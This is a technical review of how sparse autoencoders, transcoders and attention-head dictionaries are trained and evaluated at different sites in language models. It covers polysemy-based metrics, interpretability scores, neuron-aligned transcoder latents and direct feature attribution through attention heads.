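*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) compares the three sites by testing whether their SAEs separate the meanings of ambiguous words. The test uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word, taken from the Word-in-Context dataset. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the rest its meaning differs, as with the "space" in which astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth.

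For each sentence, the team ran GPT-2 Small, encoded its activation at the target word with an SAE and noted the most active latent. Ideally, two sentences would share this top latent if and only if the word has the same meaning in both. To check that these latents relate to meaning, the team looked at which tokens they promote. These included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for the astronauts' "space", and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for the space between teeth.

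Two of their measures matter most for comparing sites:

- Specificity ($s$) is the share of different-meaning pairs in which the top latent differs.
- F1 combines recall and precision. Recall ($r$) is the share of same-meaning pairs in which the top latent is the same. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that really do have the same meaning.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because the dataset has equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, it simplifies to

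$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{r + 2 - s}$$

At layer 4, the residual stream and MLP dictionaries had higher F1 than the attention dictionary, which had much higher specificity. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps distinguish the meanings of a word.

They also warn that specificity is misleading on its own, since an SAE that activates at random gets an almost perfect score. With 24,576 latents, two random choices of top latent match only once in 24,576 times, whatever the words mean. F1 has the opposite weakness, because an SAE whose top latent never changes gets 0.67 despite learning nothing about meaning. The table compares these two extremes with the team's results for two public SAEs trained on the residual stream.

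| Dictionary | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top latent never changes | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Top latent is random | About 0 | About 1 | 0.50 | About 0 |
| Public SAE for GPT-2 Small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Public SAE for Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The GPT-2 SAE has the same top latent in 94% of same-meaning pairs, but also in 62% of different-meaning pairs. Its F1 is only slightly higher than that of an SAE whose top latent never changes, and the Gemma SAE's F1 is lower.

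This undermines the conclusion about attention. By the formula, F1 rises with both recall and specificity. The attention dictionary had higher specificity but lower F1, so it must have had lower recall, meaning its top latent was also more likely to change when the meaning stayed the same.

This is probably because attention outputs depend heavily on the surrounding text, which differs in every pair. The residual stream at layer 4 probably still strongly reflects the word itself, so its top latent may often just mark the word "space". The experiment therefore shows that attention latents are more sensitive to context, as originally expected, but not that they are better at telling meanings apart. Minegishi and colleagues recommend accuracy or F1 as safer measures, and attention has the lowest F1.

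The SAEs themselves are another reason for caution. All three had the same sparsity coefficient, which doesn't guarantee the same L0 at sites whose activations differ in magnitude. They may also have been far from sparse. The team reports an L0 of 531 for its default ReLU design, on 768-dimensional activations. Kissane and colleagues' attention SAEs for the same model often had an L0 below 20. The team acknowledges that with hundreds of latents active, the top one may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

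Minegishi and colleagues also found that specificity rises from about layer 6 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and concluded that the model determines word meanings gradually. This conclusion has the same problem, because the top latent may simply become more sensitive to context in general. Between layers 4 and 6, recall fell from 0.90 to 0.81 and F1 from 0.76 to 0.75. Accuracy was lower at layer 6 for four of the five dictionary widths they tried. Deeper layers could still bring a real improvement, but rising specificity alone doesn't show it.

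### Are latents easier to interpret at some sites?

Cunningham and colleagues gave the first answer in 2023, which favoured the residual stream. To score each latent, they had GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated it and write an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten other passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

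In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, the SAE's latents scored well above individual coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the SAE was only about as good as independent component analysis, one of the two decompositions, and in the final layer it was barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex and are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

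"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" reports "mixed success" on the MLP's hidden activations. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, except in early layers. The researchers judged their training methods best suited to the residual stream because they couldn't reliably train an MLP dictionary with more live latents than neurons. They hoped later work would fix this.

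The two sites can't be ranked by their scores because the dictionaries differed in relative width and sparsity coefficient. The procedure also skipped latents that activated too rarely, so the MLP scores don't cover them.

Better training soon produced MLP dictionaries with few dead latents. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced SAEs that compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and trained them at all three sites in five layers of Pythia-2.8B. In the MLP-output SAEs, at least 94% of the 131,072 latents were alive at every layer. The residual-stream SAEs had only 32,768 latents, and almost all of them were alive at layer 4 but only 30% to 41% at layer 28. The comparison with the 2023 results isn't exact, because these SAEs were trained on the MLP's output instead of its hidden activations.

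A more recent paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), still reports slightly better automated scores for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs on MLP outputs. The scores measure whether an explanation holds on text that activates the latent and on text that doesn't. They were lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that, so the decline with depth in Pythia-70M doesn't seem to be general.

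In a larger comparison, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs of three designs at all three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used the language model Gemini Flash to explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predict their activations. The correlations between predicted and actual activations seemed lowest for attention outputs and for layer 20.

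This ranking is weak evidence, for several reasons:

- The comparison groups together SAEs with very different sparsity.
- Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, so the score partly measures how well it summarised those examples. Even an untrained SAE scored clearly above zero.
- The method may put attention at a disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues noted that language models sometimes struggled to find patterns centred on the previous or next token instead of the current one. Attention latents often depend on earlier tokens, so a low score may reflect the limits of the model doing the explaining.

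Human ratings show no such gap. In the gated SAE study, five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma 7B. They labelled each latent as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. The ratings didn't differ significantly between sites ($p = 0.92$, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large 92% of the time). With only 114 latents per site, the study could have missed a small difference. The raters didn't know which site each latent came from, though a technical problem led them to rate Gemma's attention latents separately.

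*Jumping Ahead* also had five human raters each judge one latent from each of 81 SAEs, giving 405 ratings spread evenly over the three sites. The published results compare these ratings only across SAE designs, which came out about equally interpretable, so they don't help rank the sites.

Sites with similarly interpretable features can still differ in how well SAEs reconstruct their activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs at each site in layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B, with between 53 and 65 latents active per token. The attention and MLP SAEs each raised the model's loss by about 0.008, while the residual stream SAE raised it by 0.156, roughly twenty times as much. The residual stream SAE had a quarter as many latents in total, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in Gemma 2, a different family of models.

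The human ratings also suggest that the best SAE design may depend on the site. With the three labels scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated SAEs scored 0.40 points higher than the older design on MLP outputs, 0.05 points higher on attention outputs, and slightly lower on the residual stream. The variation between sites was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), so it needs replication. If it replicates, a comparison that uses the older design at every site would make MLP features look less interpretable than they can be.

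## Which part of the MLP should a dictionary describe?

The MLP dictionaries discussed so far model different things. Some reconstruct the neurons' hidden activations, while Gemma Scope and most later suites reconstruct the MLP's output. Transcoders learn the map from the MLP's input to its output.

| What the dictionary models | Width in Gemma 2 2B | What a latent stands for | What stays unexplained |
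|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 9,216 | A pattern of neurons that fire together | What in the input made them fire |
| MLP output | 2,304 | A direction the MLP adds to the residual stream | Which neurons produced it, and from what input |
| Map from input to output | 2,304 in, 2,304 out | An input pattern, paired with the direction the MLP adds in response | Whether the MLP really computes its output this way |

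### Hidden activations

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents.

One of these latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the single neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so inspecting neurons one by one would not have revealed the latent.

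To see whether this was typical, one of the researchers rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater read passages from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have one meaning if you read only the passages that activate them most. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means the rater couldn't even guess what the typical neuron represented. The sample left out the roughly 11% of latents that never activated or did so on fewer than one token in a million.

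### Why later suites use the output

The main reason to train on MLP outputs instead of neuron activations is probably that the SAE needs fewer parameters. Bricken and colleagues warned that an SAE with 100 times as many latents as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. The MLP output in such a model is typically about 2,500 wide, so an SAE trained on it with the same million latents would need only 5 billion.

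The output also excludes information in the hidden layer that the rest of the model never receives. In Gemma 2 2B, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 9,216 numbers to 2,304, so at least 6,912 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. An SAE trained on the hidden activations has to reconstruct those dimensions too, because its training loss weights errors in every direction equally.

The drawback of training on the MLP output is that the dictionary doesn't show which neurons were active. You can map a hidden-layer latent to the output by multiplying its direction by $W_{\text{out}}$, but you can't map an output latent back to a unique pattern of neurons, since many different patterns produce the same output.

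### Learning the map

An SAE on the MLP's output can tell you that the MLP wrote a certain feature, but not what caused it to. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this is hard to fix afterwards. Let $z$ be the activation of a latent before the MLP, $y$ the MLP's output and $z'$ the activation of a latent after it. A standard estimate of how much the first latent contributes to the second is

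$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active, so it changes from one text to the next. Activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation and measure what changes downstream, also gives results that are specific to the text. For example, it might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one text, but not whether it always does so or whether a latent for English surnames would have the same effect.

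A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP with a wider, sparser one. If $x$ is now the MLP's input, then

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

This is almost the same as an SAE, except that the target is the MLP's output instead of $x$. Each latent has an encoder direction $e$, which it detects in the input, and a decoder direction $d$, which it adds to the output.

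Now take latent $i$ in one layer and latent $j$ in a later one. The first adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and the second takes the dot product of the stream with $e_j$. Because the stream is a sum, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ on the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product comes from the weights alone and is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and latent $i$ has an activation of 4, latent $i$ adds 2 to the input of latent $j$. (This ignores normalisation, and for links that pass through attention heads the attention weights have to be held fixed.)

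The same method works with the model's token embeddings. For one latent in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the encoder has the highest dot products with the embeddings of "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues picked latents at random in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what they represent without reading any text that activates them. One latent's strongest links were to earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it marks semicolons in citations, and the passages that activate it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This evidence comes from a handful of case studies rather than a systematic test.

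### Are transcoders better than SAEs?

The first evidence showed little difference in interpretability between transcoder and SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 latents from a transcoder for the layer 15 MLP of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on that MLP's input, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable.

They also compared transcoders with SAEs on the MLP output in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, transcoders raised the model's loss by no more than the SAEs did, but they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues later found that transcoders raised the loss more than output SAEs at the same L0 in Gemma 2 2B. They couldn't say whether the results differed because of the newer model, the JumpReLU design, other training details or a mistake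 in one of the two implementations.

The strongest case for transcoders comes from Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They added a skip connection, a matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

A skip transcoder includes a matrix that models the linear part of the MLP, so its sparse latents only have to model the rest. Skip transcoders and MLP-output SAEs were trained on the same data in four models. A language model then explained about 500 latents from each dictionary, and the explanations were scored on two tests. In detection, a language model uses the explanation to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

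| Model, with 32 active latents | Fuzzing, SAE → skip | Detection, SAE → skip | Rise in loss, SAE → skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% → 86.4% | 70.2% → 80.9% | 1.10% → 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% → 89.5% | 72.7% → 83.8% | 0.49% → 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% → 85.7% | 71.7% → 79.4% | 1.50% → 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% → 84.6% | 75.8% → 79.6% | 1.60% → 0.53% |

Skip transcoders do best in every comparison, and Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers stop training SAEs on MLP outputs. The result is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, for two reasons.

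The lower loss seems to come from the skip connection. Paulo and colleagues also trained plain transcoders on Pythia-160M, which scored nearly as well on interpretability but raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. That agrees with the result in Gemma 2. But the skip connection is a dense matrix with no latents to interpret, and in Gemma 2 2B it has about 5.3 million entries. Paulo and colleagues left what it does to future work, so part of what a skip transcoder reproduces is still unexplained.

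Transcoders' higher interpretability may come less from learning the MLP's input-output map than from encoding the MLP's input instead of its output, as an output SAE does. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with an SAE trained on the MLP's input, the advantage nearly vanished. Their sample was small and their rating method was different, so this is only a possibility, but a larger comparison with SAEs on the MLP input would settle it.

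*Gemma Scope 2* includes transcoders for every layer of its five Gemma 3 models, both with and without a skip connection. McDougall and colleagues give a further reason for including one. If a feature is spread over several layers, an MLP may simply pass part of it along linearly, and the skip connection can represent this without using up latents. Links between latents can still come from the weights alone, but they now include paths through the skip matrices of the layers in between. (Another variant, the cross-layer transcoder, lets each latent write to the MLP outputs of several layers.)

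### Are transcoder latents just neurons?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which shares an author with the 2025 comparison, questions whether transcoders are worth training at all. It argues that many of their latents copy single neurons, which can be read directly from the model's weights.

The test compares directions. In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ has the activation

$$a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

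where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When the activation is large and positive, the neuron responds mainly to the input direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and when it is large and negative, to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units. They call a latent neuron-aligned if its encoder matches one of these input directions and its decoder matches the same neuron's output direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both.

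At the looser threshold, only 8.9% of the latents in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B are neuron-aligned, but they activate so often that they make up 63.8% of all activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. At the stricter threshold, neuron-aligned latents account for between 14% and 59% of activations across 13 transcoders, averaged over the second half of each model. They are usually less common in early layers.

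This can be reconciled with the 2023 work. Neel Nanda, who replicated the study by Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found that single neurons explained only 4% of latents well, while 92% were spread over many neurons. Those figures count latents, not how often they activate, so a small set of latents that copy single neurons could still have accounted for many of the activations.

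The neuron-aligned latents also seem to be the ones that capture what the MLP does. The researchers compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-aligned latents alone scored just as high, and all the others together scored about 0.05. The test covered only small changes, so the other latents could still matter for larger ones.

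An alternative that takes less compute is to skip the dictionary and keep only the most active neurons on each token, usually 32 to 128 of them. On its own, this reconstructs the output of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs very badly. With a trained linear correction, it left more variance unexplained than transcoders did but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. However, the comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the researchers trained the correction partly on those predictions, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to match the MLP's output.

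Another part of the argument depends on how the transcoder was trained. The researchers checked which transcoder latents recur with different random starting weights, as they did for output SAEs. With TopK and 32,000 latents, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron-aligned. This suggests that most of the latents that aren't neuron-aligned are accidents of training. But with JumpReLU and 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those could be neuron-aligned. The researchers have no explanation for the remaining 54,000 or so. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, so it seems premature to dismiss all the latents in its transcoders that aren't neuron-aligned.

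Transcoders also capture some patterns that individual neurons don't. The researchers looked for units that respond to 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the word pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations, but they were harder to interpret over the full range, where the 2023 rater had found them so hard to read.

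In a model's middle and late layers, it makes sense to look at the most active neurons before training a dictionary, treating positive and negative activations separately. The case for a transcoder is stronger in early layers or for very specific features, and the researchers advise giving it at least four times as many latents as the MLP has neurons. The case for output SAEs is less settled than the 2025 comparison implied. They can't provide the weight-based links, but the researchers suggest, without having tested it, that output SAEs may copy fewer neurons and could be a better basis for tracing circuits.

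## How does a dictionary on concatenated attention heads work?

An SAE on an MLP's output shows what the MLP wrote, but not what in the input caused it. The cause is easier to trace in attention because, although a head computes its attention weights non-linearly, the way it then uses them is linear. Researchers can therefore split an attention latent's activation into exact contributions from each head and each earlier token. Kissane and colleagues designed their dictionaries to make this split easy.

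### From heads to latents

For each layer, they recorded every head's weighted average of value vectors, $z^h$, concatenated these into $z_{\text{cat}}$ and trained a single SAE to reconstruct the result. The training loss doesn't depend on where one head's entries end and the next head's begin, so a latent can use any mixture of heads. If two heads each supply half of a feature, a joint SAE can represent it with one latent, whereas separate SAEs for each head would at best learn two partial latents, with no sign that they belong together. One latent in the joint SAE, for questions that start with "Which", drew on three heads, each of which explained more than 10% of the variance in the latent's activation.

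Most of the GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 latents, 32 times the dimension of the input vector, and those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. Kissane and colleagues trained them on sequences of only 128 tokens, so the dictionaries could not learn features that depend on more distant text, although attention can reach much further back.

### Is the joined vector as wide as the model?

Kissane and colleagues define $z_{\text{cat}}$ as having the same width as the residual stream. That is true of the models they used, but not of many newer ones, as the sizes listed in *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* show.

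| Model | Heads × entries per head | Length of $z_{\text{cat}}$ | Width of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 × 64 | 768 | 768 |
| Gemma-2B (first generation) | 8 × 256 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Gemma-7B (first generation) | 16 × 256 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 × 256 | 2,048 | 2,304 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 × 256 | 4,096 | 3,584 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32 × 128 | 4,096 | 4,608 |

An SAE can be trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$ of any length, but whether $z_{\text{cat}}$ is longer or shorter than the residual stream vector affects what the SAE has to reconstruct. In Gemma 2 9B, $W_O$ maps 4,096 numbers to 3,584, so at least 512 dimensions of $z_{\text{cat}}$ never reach the residual stream, but an SAE trained before $W_O$ still has to reconstruct them. In Gemma 2 2B, $W_O$ maps 2,048 numbers to 2,304, so it doesn't have to discard any dimensions, and the heads together can write to at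 most 2,048 dimensions of the residual stream.

Newer models also let heads share value vectors to save memory. All eight heads of Gemma-2B share one set of value vectors, and in Gemma 2 each pair of heads shares a set. Each head still averages the shared vectors with its own attention weights, so it has its own $z^h$ and its own part of $z_{\text{cat}}$.

### Weight-based head attribution

Because every head has its own block of coordinates in $z_{\text{cat}}$, a latent's direction $d_i$ splits into one slice per head, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}$ and so on. Kissane and colleagues use the length of each slice to estimate how strongly that head writes the feature. Head $k$'s share of latent $i$ is

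$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

If a layer has three heads and a latent's slices have lengths 0.90, 0.40 and 0.17, the lengths add up to 1.47. The heads' shares are then 0.90/1.47, 0.40/1.47 and 0.17/1.47, or about 61%, 27% and 12%.

The calculation needs only the SAE's weights, so it gives the same answer for every text. You can also rank all the latents in a layer by their share for one head and read the top few to get an idea of what that head does. Kissane and colleagues call this a rough heuristic, partly because the ranking favours latents that rely mostly on a single head and so misses what the heads do together.

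The exact percentages are also somewhat arbitrary, since squared lengths are just as natural a choice and would give the same three heads 81%, 16% and 3%. The formula measures the slices before $W_O$, so if $W_O$ shrinks a long slice to almost nothing, the head has a large share but adds little to the residual stream. Using the length of $W_O^k\, d_{i,k}$ instead would correct for this.

Latents do not always belong to particular heads. In the two-layer model that Kissane and colleagues studied, 586 latents had a share of at least 60% for one head. But Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found almost no such concentration in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They were looking for the heads that read text within images, because a written word can make CLIP misclassify the object beside it.

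Liu and colleagues compared a joint encoder for all heads with a separate encoder for each head, using the same total number of latents, number active at once and training data. The joint version reconstructed better, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) 17% to 23% lower. However, the head that a latent relied on most accounted for only 10% to 14% of that latent, measured by squared size. The largest share can't be smaller than an even split, which would be 6% to 8% per head, so assigning these latents to single heads means very little.

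How much this matters depends on what the assignment is for. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of ranking heads and checked each against the effect of actually suppressing each head:

- One ranking used how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. With separate encoders, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.71 in a smaller CLIP model and 0.40 in a larger one. With the joint encoder, it fell to 0.49 and 0.12.
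- The other used how much a latent's activation depends on the parts of an image that contain text. It did about equally well with either encoder.

These are image encoders, so language models may behave differently, and the 586 latents suggest that at least some do. Anyone using head shares should first check how concentrated they are. If the largest share is close to what an even split would give, a joint dictionary can still describe the layer, but it isn't much use for studying individual heads.

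### Direct feature attribution

Head shares describe a latent in general. To find out what activated it on a particular text, Kissane and colleagues use the encoder. Before the ReLU, and leaving out the bias, a latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder weights $w_i$ with $z_{\text{cat}}$. This splits into one term per head:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = w_i \cdot z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_h w_{i,h} \cdot z^h$$

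Each $z^h$ is itself a weighted average of value vectors from the current and earlier tokens, so every term splits again by source position $j$:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_h \sum_j a_j^h \left( w_{i,h} \cdot v_j^h \right)$$

This is direct feature attribution (DFA). Adding up the terms for each head gives DFA by head, and adding them up for each source position gives DFA by source position.

In this invented example, a layer has two heads, the tokens are "black", "board" and "black", and a latent is active on the last token. Each cell shows an attention weight multiplied by the dot product for the corresponding value vector.

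| Source token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "black" | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 |
| "board" | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Second "black" | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

Head 1 contributes 3.7 of the 4.7, almost all of it from "board". Contributions can also be negative, and then the positive ones add up to more than the total.

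The sum is linear in the value vectors only if you treat the attention weights as constants. In the running model, the weights depend non-linearly on the residual stream, through comparisons between tokens. They have definite values on any given text, so the split is exact for that text. But you can't use it to predict what would happen if you changed "board" to another word, because the attention weights would change too. It also doesn't explain why head 1 attended to "board".

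### Tracing a latent through earlier layers

The trace can continue past the source token. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream, as long as you also freeze the scale that normalisation divides by, and the stream is a sum of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs. Kissane and colleagues use this in a method called recursive direct feature attribution (RDFA), which combines their dictionaries with a set of residual-stream SAEs for the same model:

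1. Choose an attention latent that is active on some token.
2. Split its activation by source position and pick a position that contributes a lot.
3. Use a residual-stream SAE to divide the stream at that position into latents, and calculate how much each one contributes.
4. Split the contribution of a stream latent between the embedding and the outputs of earlier attention and MLP sublayers.
5. Use the attention SAEs for those earlier layers to divide their outputs into latents.
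6. Pick one of these latents and start again, with the source position as the new end point.

In one of their examples, they start from an attention latent in layer 10 on the final token of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The largest contributions come from "is" (0.52) and "friend" (0.31), and only 0.11 comes directly from "Dave". Tracing back from "is", they find an attention latent in layer 2 that activates on tokens following "Dave". Some of the information about Dave therefore seems to reach the end of the sentence through "is".

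The example also shows how incomplete such a trace can be. At "is", the largest single contribution is the residual-stream SAE's error, which accounts for 0.13 of the 0.52. For the stream latent traced further back, the largest contribution comes from the MLP in layer 5, where the method stops.

The tracing stops at an MLP because MLPs are non-linear, so an MLP's output can't be attributed exactly to the parts of its input. The tool that Kissane and colleagues released therefore follows links only between attention layers.

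If you replace each MLP with a transcoder, you can also trace through the transcoder's active latents, but its error adds another unexplained term.

### Before or after $W_O$

Lieberum et al. and McDougall et al. followed Kissane et al. and trained the two Gemma Scope suites on activations from before $W_O$, whereas the Llama Scope and Qwen3 teams used activations from after it.

After $W_O$, the heads no longer have separate coordinates, so the SAE's decoder directions can't be split into per-head slices and weight-based head attribution is impossible. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that $W_O$ squeezes the heads' joint output into fewer effective dimensions, so inverting $W_O$ to recover the slices in a model like Llama-3.1-8B would greatly magnify small errors.

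Direct feature attribution survives, at least in principle. If $e_i$ is the encoder direction of an SAE trained after $W_O$, then

$$e_i \cdot (W_O\, z_{\text{cat}}) = \sum_h \left( (W_O^h)^\top e_i \right) \cdot z^h$$

You can still calculate how much each head and each source token contributed to a feature on a given text if you record the individual heads' outputs while running the model. But you can't tell from the SAE's weights which heads write the feature.

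Training after $W_O$ also has an advantage, because the loss then measures errors in the vector that the model passes on. An SAE trained before $W_O$ gives the parts of $z_{\text{cat}}$ that $W_O$ shrinks or discards as much weight as the rest. This difference is a reason to doubt Kissane and colleagues' expectation that the two sites yield the same features. A linear map can carry any feature across, but unless it stretches all directions equally, it changes which features reduce the loss most when given a latent. Liu and colleagues' design is a compromise that encodes the heads' outputs before $W_O$ but measures the error after it.

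### How good are the dictionaries?

Kissane and colleagues evaluated a dictionary for each layer of GPT-2 Small, one for layer 6 of Gemma-2B and one for the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model.

| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
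| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
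| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |

Layer 0 has the best results. On average only 3 latents are active per token, yet they recover 99% of the loss, and 97% of the latents are interpretable. This may be because attention in layer 0 reads the token embeddings before any other layer has added context. Layer 8 has the worst results in GPT-2, with 20 active latents, 76% of the loss recovered and 60% of the latents interpretable.

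The interpretability figures come from only 30 random latents per dictionary, rated by two of the researchers, so 97% means 29 of 30 and 60% means 18 of 30. The raters used a fairly strict standard, looking for a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples as well as in weaker ones, but they were judging their own dictionaries. The intervals for GPT-2 layers 0, 2 and 4 don't overlap with those for layers 8 and 11, but the intervals for every other pair of layers do, so the table is poor evidence for any finer ranking. The percentages exclude latents that activated on fewer than one in 100,000 inputs.

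Loss recovered is hard to compare between layers, even at the same site, because zeroing the attention output probably does more damage in some layers than in others. The scores of 99% in layer 0 and 76% in layer 8 therefore don't show which SAE raises the loss more. Kissane and colleagues recommend recording the raw losses as well, but the table doesn't include them. The table also can't show whether the method works less well in larger models. The Gemma-2B dictionary had over four times as many active latents as any of the others and still recovered less of the loss, but it is a single dictionary and was trained differently.

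A dictionary with a good average score can still fail on particular tasks. Kissane and colleagues tested the GPT-2 dictionaries on sentences in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". When they replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its reconstruction, the model's preference for the right name stayed about the same for layers 1 to 6. It fell noticeably for layers 7 and 8, and also for layer 0, even though the table lists 99% for that layer. For layers 9 to 11 the preference grew stronger, but the model's overall predictions changed so much that the researchers think the reconstructions were breaking something. They suggest that late layers need a separate latent for each name, and that most names are too rare for the SAEs to have learned one.

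## What have these dictionaries shown about attention heads?

Researchers have mostly used attention dictionaries to guess what particular heads do. Some of these guesses now have good support because Kissane and colleagues tested them with experiments that don't involve an SAE. Nearly all the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small.

### Families of latents

Kissane and colleagues found induction latents, like the one for "board", and two other kinds of latents in every model they studied. Local context latents are active for a short stretch of text with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context latents can stay active for almost a whole passage, such as one about pets. The researchers don't think these are the only kinds.

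They studied one latent of each kind in detail, all in the two-layer model GELU-2L. They used direct feature attribution to find which earlier tokens activate each one.

| Latent | Earlier tokens that activate it | Share of variance they explain | What the latent promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "board" is next by induction | "board" | Over 99.9%, for activations above 5 | "board" |
| In a question starting with "Which" | "Which" | Over 95%, for activations above 2 | Question marks |
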